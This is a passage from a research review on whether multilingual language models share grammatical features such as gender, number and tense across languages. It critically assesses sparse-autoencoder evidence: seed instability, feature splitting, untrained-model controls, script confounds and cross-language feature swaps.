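#### Separating nouns from people in Spanish and French

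In *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, Xiao and Li (2026) tried to separate the two kinds of gender within a language. They placed about 6,000 inanimate nouns in neutral template sentences, first in Spanish and then in French. They took the difference between the average masculine and average feminine vectors as a direction for grammatical gender, then removed it from the nouns and from 100 pairs of job titles, such as *actor* and *actriz*.

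They tested mBERT, XLM-R and a single-language model for each of the two languages. Depending on the model, removal closed 96–99% of the gap between masculine and feminine nouns, but only 8–24% of the gap for job titles. The noun result is almost guaranteed, because subtracting the difference between two averages makes them equal along every axis. The job titles are the real test, and their result suggests that a person's gender has a large component separate from noun gender.

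The size is harder to judge because the paper describes the axis for measuring the gaps in two ways. It is probably the separate axis that the paper defines for male and female people, since both gaps would be exactly zero along the removed direction. The job titles also differ in their endings, so the remaining gap may partly reflect grammar.

Xiao and Li fitted each direction separately and didn't test the Spanish one on French nouns. Even a successful transfer would be ambiguous, since the two languages inherited the gender of many nouns from Latin, as with *luna* and *lune* ("moon"), both feminine. Xiao and Li cite Schröter and Basirat's results as a reason to be cautious about languages with other gender systems.

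Noun gender isn't completely arbitrary. In *What an Elegant Bridge*, Mihaylov and Shtedritski (2024) had a language model describe nouns with adjectives, then translated the adjectives into English. A classifier trained on the adjectives from nine languages could predict the gender of nouns in a tenth language. Some of what looks like shared noun gender may therefore come from meanings and associations that languages have in common.

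On balance, the evidence that models share gender across languages is about the gender of people. The steering experiments and the causal tests by Boguraev and colleagues used only pronouns for named people. The gender features that English shares with French in the SAE study probably concern people too, since English doesn't assign gender to nouns like "sun".

Nouns whose gender differs between languages would provide a clearer test. The word for "moon" is feminine in French (*la lune*) and masculine in German (*der Mond*), while the word for "sun" is masculine in French (*le soleil*) and feminine in German (*die Sonne*). A feature for masculine nouns should be active on *soleil* and *Mond* but not on *Sonne* or *lune*, and a feature for male people should be inactive on all four.

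### German articles as rules or memorised forms

To share noun gender across languages, a model must represent gender separately from the words that show it. *Understanding or Memorizing?* (Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold, 2026) tested this for the German word for "the", whose form depends on both gender and case.

| Gender | Nominative | Accusative | Dative | Genitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | der | den | dem | des |
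| Neuter | das | das | dem | des |
| Feminine | die | die | der | der |

The German article *der* is both masculine nominative, as in *der Hund* "the dog", and feminine dative, as in *mit der Katze* "with the cat". A model could predict it by combining gender and case, or by learning which contexts *der* tends to appear in.

The team used GRADIEND, which looks for changes to a model's weights instead of its activations. For a sentence with a hidden article, it computes how the weights would have to change to favour a different article. It compresses many such changes into one number and expands it into a single direction in which to update the weights. The team trained a separate direction for each swap, such as *die* to *der* in the nominative, and applied it weakly enough to preserve at least 99% of the model's general performance.

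In five of the six models, the *die*-to-*der* update made *der* more likely in the dative, as if it simply favoured that word. If the update made the model treat feminine nouns as masculine, it should instead have made *der* less likely there and *dem* more likely, as in *mit dem Hund*. However, the same update also made *des* more likely in the masculine genitive, as a general shift towards masculine would.

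Another update, for GermanBERT, was meant to turn the feminine genitive into the accusative by changing *der* to *die*. It raised the probability of *die* by 1.85 percentage points in the genitive, but also by 0.66 points in the masculine nominative, which differs in both gender and case. Update directions for the same pair of articles also affected many of the same weights. The highest overlap between two directions averaged 75–90% across the models, depending on the articles, compared with 39% for a control group of directions involving different articles.

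Drechsel and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised some associations rather than relying on rules alone. These numbers are weaker evidence of memorisation than they appear, because a model that follows rules still needs weights to produce the word *der* once a rule has selected it. An update to those weights would favour *der* everywhere and overlap with other updates for the same word. The training doesn't rule this out. GRADIEND is trained to output no change for sentences with other genders and cases, but the training doesn't penalise an update that affects those sentences once applied.

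The effects were also small, mostly below one percentage point, and the automatic labels for gender and case were right in only 82% of the examples the team checked by hand. Llama showed the least spillover, but it was also one of the models that needed an extra component to predict a hidden article.

The experiment covered only German, so it can't show that German gender is separate from French or Russian gender. It does identify a limit on sharing, since any facts a model stores about the word *der* are of no use in a language without that word.

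### Language-specific or only untested

The best evidence for language-specific processing concerns the last step, when the model produces a particular word form. Qwen needs feed-forward blocks for English past-tense verbs, and Gemma 2B uses partly separate neurons for English and Spanish verbs. Both results come from the models' own predictions.

The evidence for language-specific values is less direct. mBERT has language-specific directions for the gender of people, but this has only been shown with classifiers. BLOOM has a feature for regular English plurals, and gradient-based estimates indicate that it affects verb agreement. Each model also has shared directions or features for the same category. None of these studies found a category that a model keeps entirely separate for each language.

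Many of the values most likely to be language-specific haven't been tested. Brinkmann and colleagues required at least six languages per value, which excludes the most likely ones, and the 14 values they compared don't include the neuter, the dual, the future or the Turkish past tense for events the speaker didn't witness. The poor transfer of English future-tense features to German could come from a general preference for the present tense, and the low similarity among languages without verb agreement could be noise.

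The Arabic dual would be one of the easiest untested cases to check. Comparing how strongly feature 31536, Llama 3's shared feature for plural nouns, activates on *kitāb* ("book"), *kitābān* ("two books") and *kutub* ("books") would show whether it responds to the dual as it does to the plural.

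## How reliable sparse-autoencoder features are as evidence

Checking feature 31536 against the Arabic dual assumes that the feature reflects how Llama 3 represents number. It could instead come from one of many ways to divide up the same activations, and a second SAE might divide them differently. The features two languages share depend on the SAE's training as well as the model.

In an October 2026 survey of 138 studies of SAEs in language processing, Lamsiyah and colleagues separate four claims: that an SAE recovers a structure in the model, that a feature's description is accurate, that the model uses the feature in its own computation, and that the feature is useful for a task. Recovery can depend heavily on the SAE's settings. In one experiment cited in the survey, researchers generated artificial activations from 128 known features, and one type of SAE recovered 98.4% of them when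 it could use 20 features at a time but only 23.4% when it could use 50. Recovery can't be checked this way in a language model because nobody has a list of its true features.

### Retraining with another seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs that differed only in their seed, the number that determines an SAE's random starting weights. Each had 32,768 features for a feed-forward block of Pythia-160M, and both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Paulo and Belrose then matched each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other, choosing the pairs so that their directions were as similar as possible on average.

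Features in two SAEs were paired twice, once by comparing the directions that each SAE uses to rebuild the activations and once by comparing the weights that it uses to detect each feature. A feature counted as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared. In larger SAEs for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, 30% were. Among nine SAEs trained for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight.

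Retraining an SAE with a new seed can change how much the languages appear to share, even though the language model stays the same. The SAE could represent similar English and Spanish number directions, like those in the discussion of causal subspaces, with one feature or two, depending on the seed. If the dot product of the two directions is 0.8, a feature halfway between them captures (1 + 0.8)/2 = 90% of the squared length of each, so one feature would reconstruct them almost as well as two.

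Brinkmann and colleagues report results from only one SAE per model, so it is unknown how much their overlap of up to 50% would vary between SAEs. Their features are probably more stable than an overlap of 30% or 42% between seeds suggests, because Paulo and Belrose found more overlap for smaller dictionaries and for gated SAEs. Frequently active features also tended to recur across seeds, and plural nouns are common. But longer training increased the overlap between seeds, and the SAEs for Llama 3 and Aya were trained on only 250 million tokens.

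Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2B on different numbers of tokens and matched their features with those of an SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The table gives the percentage of features that matched under the same 0.7 threshold.

| Type of SAE | 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 28% | 41% | 47% |
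| BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |

The smaller runs reconstructed the activations almost as well as the full one, so good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has settled on stable features. The percentages may also be higher than they would be for runs with different seeds. Two of the three matched pairs the paper describes have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless both runs had started from the same random weights.

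Some grammatical features seem stable. The best-matched example in the paper responds to comparatives, often followed by "than", and the best-matched example Paulo and Belrose describe responds to adverbs such as "often". These are only two examples, and neither concerns number, gender or tense.

Researchers could check whether the result depends on the random seed by training several SAEs with different seeds and repeating the whole analysis with each. The other SAEs wouldn't need an exact match for feature 31536. If every SAE had some feature active on plurals in English, German, Finnish and Indonesian, the sharing would be unlikely to come from the seed. Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that unstable features lie in subspaces that recur across SAEs, so researchers could also compare groups of features.

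Seed instability is a bigger problem when each language has its own SAE. Zhou and Salhan (2025), in *Extended Abstract for "Linguistic Universals"*, propose training a separate model and SAE for each language and aligning the features by their activations. If only 40% of the French and Turkish features matched, two SAEs trained on the same French model might share no more than that.

### Features that split and merge

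The size of the dictionary also affects which features an SAE learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 features. They moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones and checked whether the reconstruction improved.

Some features improved it, which means the smaller SAE had missed something. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. Others made it worse because they duplicated what the smaller SAE already had. Many of these were narrower versions of an existing feature (feature splitting), and some combined several existing features into one.

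The researchers illustrate combination with coloured shapes. A small SAE might have separate features for "blue" and "square", while a larger one might have a single feature for "blue square". The sparsity penalty encourages such combined features. As a grammatical example, suppose a French plural noun has the vector p + q, where p is the plural direction, q is a direction for French text, and the two are perpendicular unit vectors.

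| Features in the dictionary | Activations | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| "plural" and "French" | 1 and 1 | 2λ |
| "French plural" | √2 | 1.41λ |

Both options reconstruct the vector exactly, but the combined feature incurs a smaller sparsity penalty. Combined features also take up more of the dictionary, because each language needs its own. For 23 languages and 14 grammatical values, there would be 23 + 14 = 37 separate features or up to 23 × 14 = 322 combined ones. A large SAE could therefore have a different plural feature for each language even if the model had a single plural direction. A very small SAE could instead merge directions that are separate in the model.

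To see how common such combinations are, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 features. The second SAE rebuilt each direction from about four simpler ones and explained 55% of the variance in the directions. It split a feature for Einstein into parts for science, famous people and Germany, among others. The remaining 45% of the variance may be specific to individual features, or the second SAE's dictionary of 2,304 entries may have been too small to capture it.

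A related problem, absorption, could hide sharing between languages. In absorption, a narrow feature activates in place of a general one on some words the general one should cover. If an SAE had a feature for the word "children", for example, the general plural feature might not activate on "children" but still activate on German *Kinder*. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore warn that an inactive feature is not evidence that the information is missing.

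Repeating the overlap study at several dictionary sizes would show how much the result depends on dictionary size. Comparing feature directions could also reveal sharing that a count of common features misses. For example, separate features for French and Turkish plurals might point in nearly the same direction.

### Interpretable features in untrained models

A feature can look meaningful even if the model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each SAE after reading text that activated them. It then used each description to judge whether marked words in new text activated the feature.

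In many settings, especially with larger models, the descriptions were about as accurate for the random models as for the trained ones. In a control where each word got a new random vector every time it appeared, accuracy was close to chance. The random models evidently preserve the identity of the words, which is enough for an SAE to find features that can be described.

But features from random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those from trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

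Token features, which respond to particular tokens rather than to grammar, could produce some of the overlap between languages. If a tokenizer splits off the final -s of some English, Spanish, French and Portuguese plurals, a feature for the token "s" would look like a plural feature in all four languages. Features for punctuation, numerals and names could also add to this overlap. Token features can't explain feature 31536, which activates on plural nouns that have no ending in common.

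Brinkmann and colleagues don't report an overlap for an untrained model. Repeating their analysis on Llama 3 with random weights would show how much of the 50% overlap comes from tokens alone. This objection applies less to their steering results, because a model with random weights can't translate a sentence or change its tense.

Boguraev and colleagues cite the results on seeds, dictionary size and untrained models as reasons to search for causal subspaces instead of sparse-autoencoder features, though that method needs similar controls.

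### What an English-heavy dictionary can miss

The mostly English training text may have left gaps in the dictionary. Brinkmann and colleagues tested their Llama 3 SAE on web text in nine languages, including the four in the steering experiment. Their measure uses the model's loss, which is higher when the model gives the correct next token a lower probability. The loss recovered is

(loss with reconstruction − loss with zeros) / (original loss − loss with zeros)

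The score is 1 if the reconstruction leaves the model's loss unchanged and 0 if it is no better than setting every activation to zero. For example, if the original loss is 2, the loss with zeros is 12 and the loss with the reconstruction is 3, the score is (3 − 12)/(2 − 12) = 0.9.

| Language | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| French | 0.929 |
| English | 0.926 |
| Indonesian | 0.921 |
| German | 0.903 |
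| Dutch | 0.900 |
| Japanese | 0.876 |
| Finnish | 0.858 |
| Turkish | 0.852 |
| Chinese | 0.812 |

The difference between English and Chinese is larger than it looks, because setting all activations to zero is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score. If zeroing the activations raises the loss by 10 in both languages, the reconstruction raises it by 0.74 in English and 1.88 in Chinese. Because the loss is logarithmic, the typical probability of the correct token falls to about 48% of its original value in English and 15% in Chinese.

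The amount of training text in each language can't fully explain the differences, since French scores slightly higher than English. The test passages also differ between languages, and setting activations to zero may do more damage in some languages than in others. The table covers only 8 of the 23 languages in the overlap study and leaves out Arabic, Hebrew and Russian. There are no figures for Aya.

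The measure also covers everything in the activations, from vocabulary to topic, so it doesn't show whether the SAE captures a language's grammar. An English-heavy SAE may therefore score high and still lack features for distinctions found only in other languages, which is the problem raised about the overlap study.

The Turkish forms *geldi* and *gelmiş* both mean "came", but *gelmiş* is used when the speaker didn't witness the arrival. Both might activate the same past-tense feature as English "came", leaving the difference between them in the SAE's error term ε. The Arabic dual and the gender of inanimate nouns could be lost from the features in the same way. A probe trained on ε could test this. If it distinguished *gelmiş* from *geldi* but a probe trained on the SAE's features couldn't, the model would contain information that the features miss.

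### Dictionaries trained on many languages

SAEs trained on more balanced text also show a lot of sharing. Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya* describes SAEs released in 2026 for the four versions of Tiny Aya, a 3.35-billion-parameter model covering more than 70 languages. The SAEs' training text was balanced across 61 languages, and each SAE has 16,384 features for layer 28 of 36.

The researchers classified each feature by the languages and scripts in which it was active, using translations of the same sentences. In the main version of the model, about 76% of the features were active across many languages and scripts, 6% mainly in one script and 1.4% mainly in one language, and the rest were mixed. Most features can therefore be shared even when the dictionary is not English-heavy.

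The 76% isn't comparable with the 50% overlap in the main study, because it covers all features, not just those with the most influence on a grammatical value. One of the shared features, for example, responds to ordinal numbers in six scripts. The figure also depends on the threshold for counting a feature as active. The team trained the SAE to use 64 features per token, but about 140 are active when it runs, and some of the weakly active ones may count as universal only because of these extra activations.

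The small group of language-specific features is even more sensitive to the method. The SAE uses about 645 features for an average Irish token, 143 for English and 90 for Gujarati. Irish at first accounted for 752 of the 941 language-specific features. After the team corrected for the differences in features per token, 226 remained, 93 of them Irish, and 40 of the 61 languages had one or none.

A few of the language-specific features concern grammar, including one for Nepali verb endings and one for the Javanese relative pronoun *sing*. The team checked the descriptions of these features by hand but did not test whether the features affect which word the model produces. It also used one seed and one layer, and the training text did not include six African languages that the model supports.

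The closest comparison with the main study is the BLOOM crosscoder from Bayazit and colleagues, which was trained on more balanced text and also had a widely shared plural-noun feature. To isolate the effect of the training text, researchers would need to train two SAEs on the same model, one with The Pile and one with balanced text, and compare the overlap for each grammatical value.

### Script as a confound

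Languages written in the same alphabet share letters and often tokens, so some of their shared features may reflect spelling. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* by rewriting sentences from languages with other scripts, such as Hindi and Chinese, in Latin letters. In Llama and Gemma models, they looked for neurons and SAE features that were active mainly in one language, before and after the change of script.

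The two sets overlapped little, with an intersection over union typically below 0.3, and the romanised text shared almost no such features with English. Shuffling the words of a sentence made much less difference, with overlaps often above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts. Many of these features therefore seem to respond more to how the text looks than to its syntax.

Verma and colleagues selected features that respond mainly to one language, which excludes shared features by design, so their result doesn't show that grammatical features depend on script. They found that the neurons and features that persisted when the script changed carried the most information about a language's grammatical type and ancestry.

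Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, looked at all active features and got a different result. Serbian is written in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and letters convert almost one to one, but the two versions share no tokens in Gemma's tokenizer. Karne compared the features active on the last token of 30 sentences, using Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

| Sentences compared | Average overlap |
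|---|---|
| Same Serbian sentence, two scripts | 0.58 |
| Original in one script, paraphrase in the other | 0.47 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences, two scripts | 0.28 |
| Unrelated Serbian and English sentences | 0.19 |

The overlap for the same sentence rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest. Both Serbian scripts are common in everyday text, but automatically romanized Hindi is not, so the models have had more opportunity to learn that the two Serbian versions are equivalent. However, the result concerns whole sentences, so most of the overlap could come from their meaning.

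Script could matter in the main study because 13 of its 23 languages use the Latin alphabet, as do all the published examples for the plural feature 31536 and the past-tense feature 10710. Feature 22860 is better evidence against a script effect because it is influential in 15 languages with gender. At most ten of the Latin-alphabet languages have gender, so at least five of the 15 use another script. Serbian would allow a cleaner test, since the same singular and plural nouns could be written in both Latin and Cyrillic without changing the grammar.

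### Swapping values between languages

A model can activate the same feature in two languages without using it in the same way in both. In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Bogdanov and Huang tested this for mathematical reasoning, not grammar. They gave five models school maths problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, and kept the problems that a model solved in all six languages.

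They trained two SAEs for each layer they studied, an ordinary one and one they call geometry-invariant. The geometry-invariant SAE had an extra training objective that rewarded it for representing solutions to the same problem in different languages with similar features. They then took the features active in both of two languages and replaced their values in one language with their values in the other. If the features were interchangeable, this should hardly change the model's next-token probabilities.

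The extra objective made the features more similar across languages at nearly every layer. Both SAEs used the same model, so the increase came entirely from the dictionary. The next table shows how often the objective also made the swaps less disruptive per shared feature. The middle column gives the proportion of active features that two languages had in common in the ordinary SAE.

| Model | Features shared in the ordinary SAE | Layers where swaps became less disruptive |
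|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B | 11–15%, rising to 50–62% in later layers | 25 of 25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | 7 of 17 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% | 0 of 16 |

The results were mixed in Phi-3-mini, the fifth model. Llama's low figure doesn't contradict the extensive sharing that Brinkmann and colleagues found in a larger Llama model, because the solutions in different languages were written independently and the researchers compared tokens at the same distance from the end. Those tokens might be a verb in one language and a number in another. The extra objective may also have favoured features that identify a problem, for example by its topic, over features for steps of reasoning.

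The same test would work for grammar. In "The students near the teacher", a researcher could set feature 31536 to its activation on *Studenten* in the German version, which should leave the English verb plural. Setting it to its activation on the German singular *Student* should make "is" more likely. If only the second swap worked as expected, the two languages might share a direction but use it at different strengths. That would fit the steering experiment, where each language needed separate tuning.
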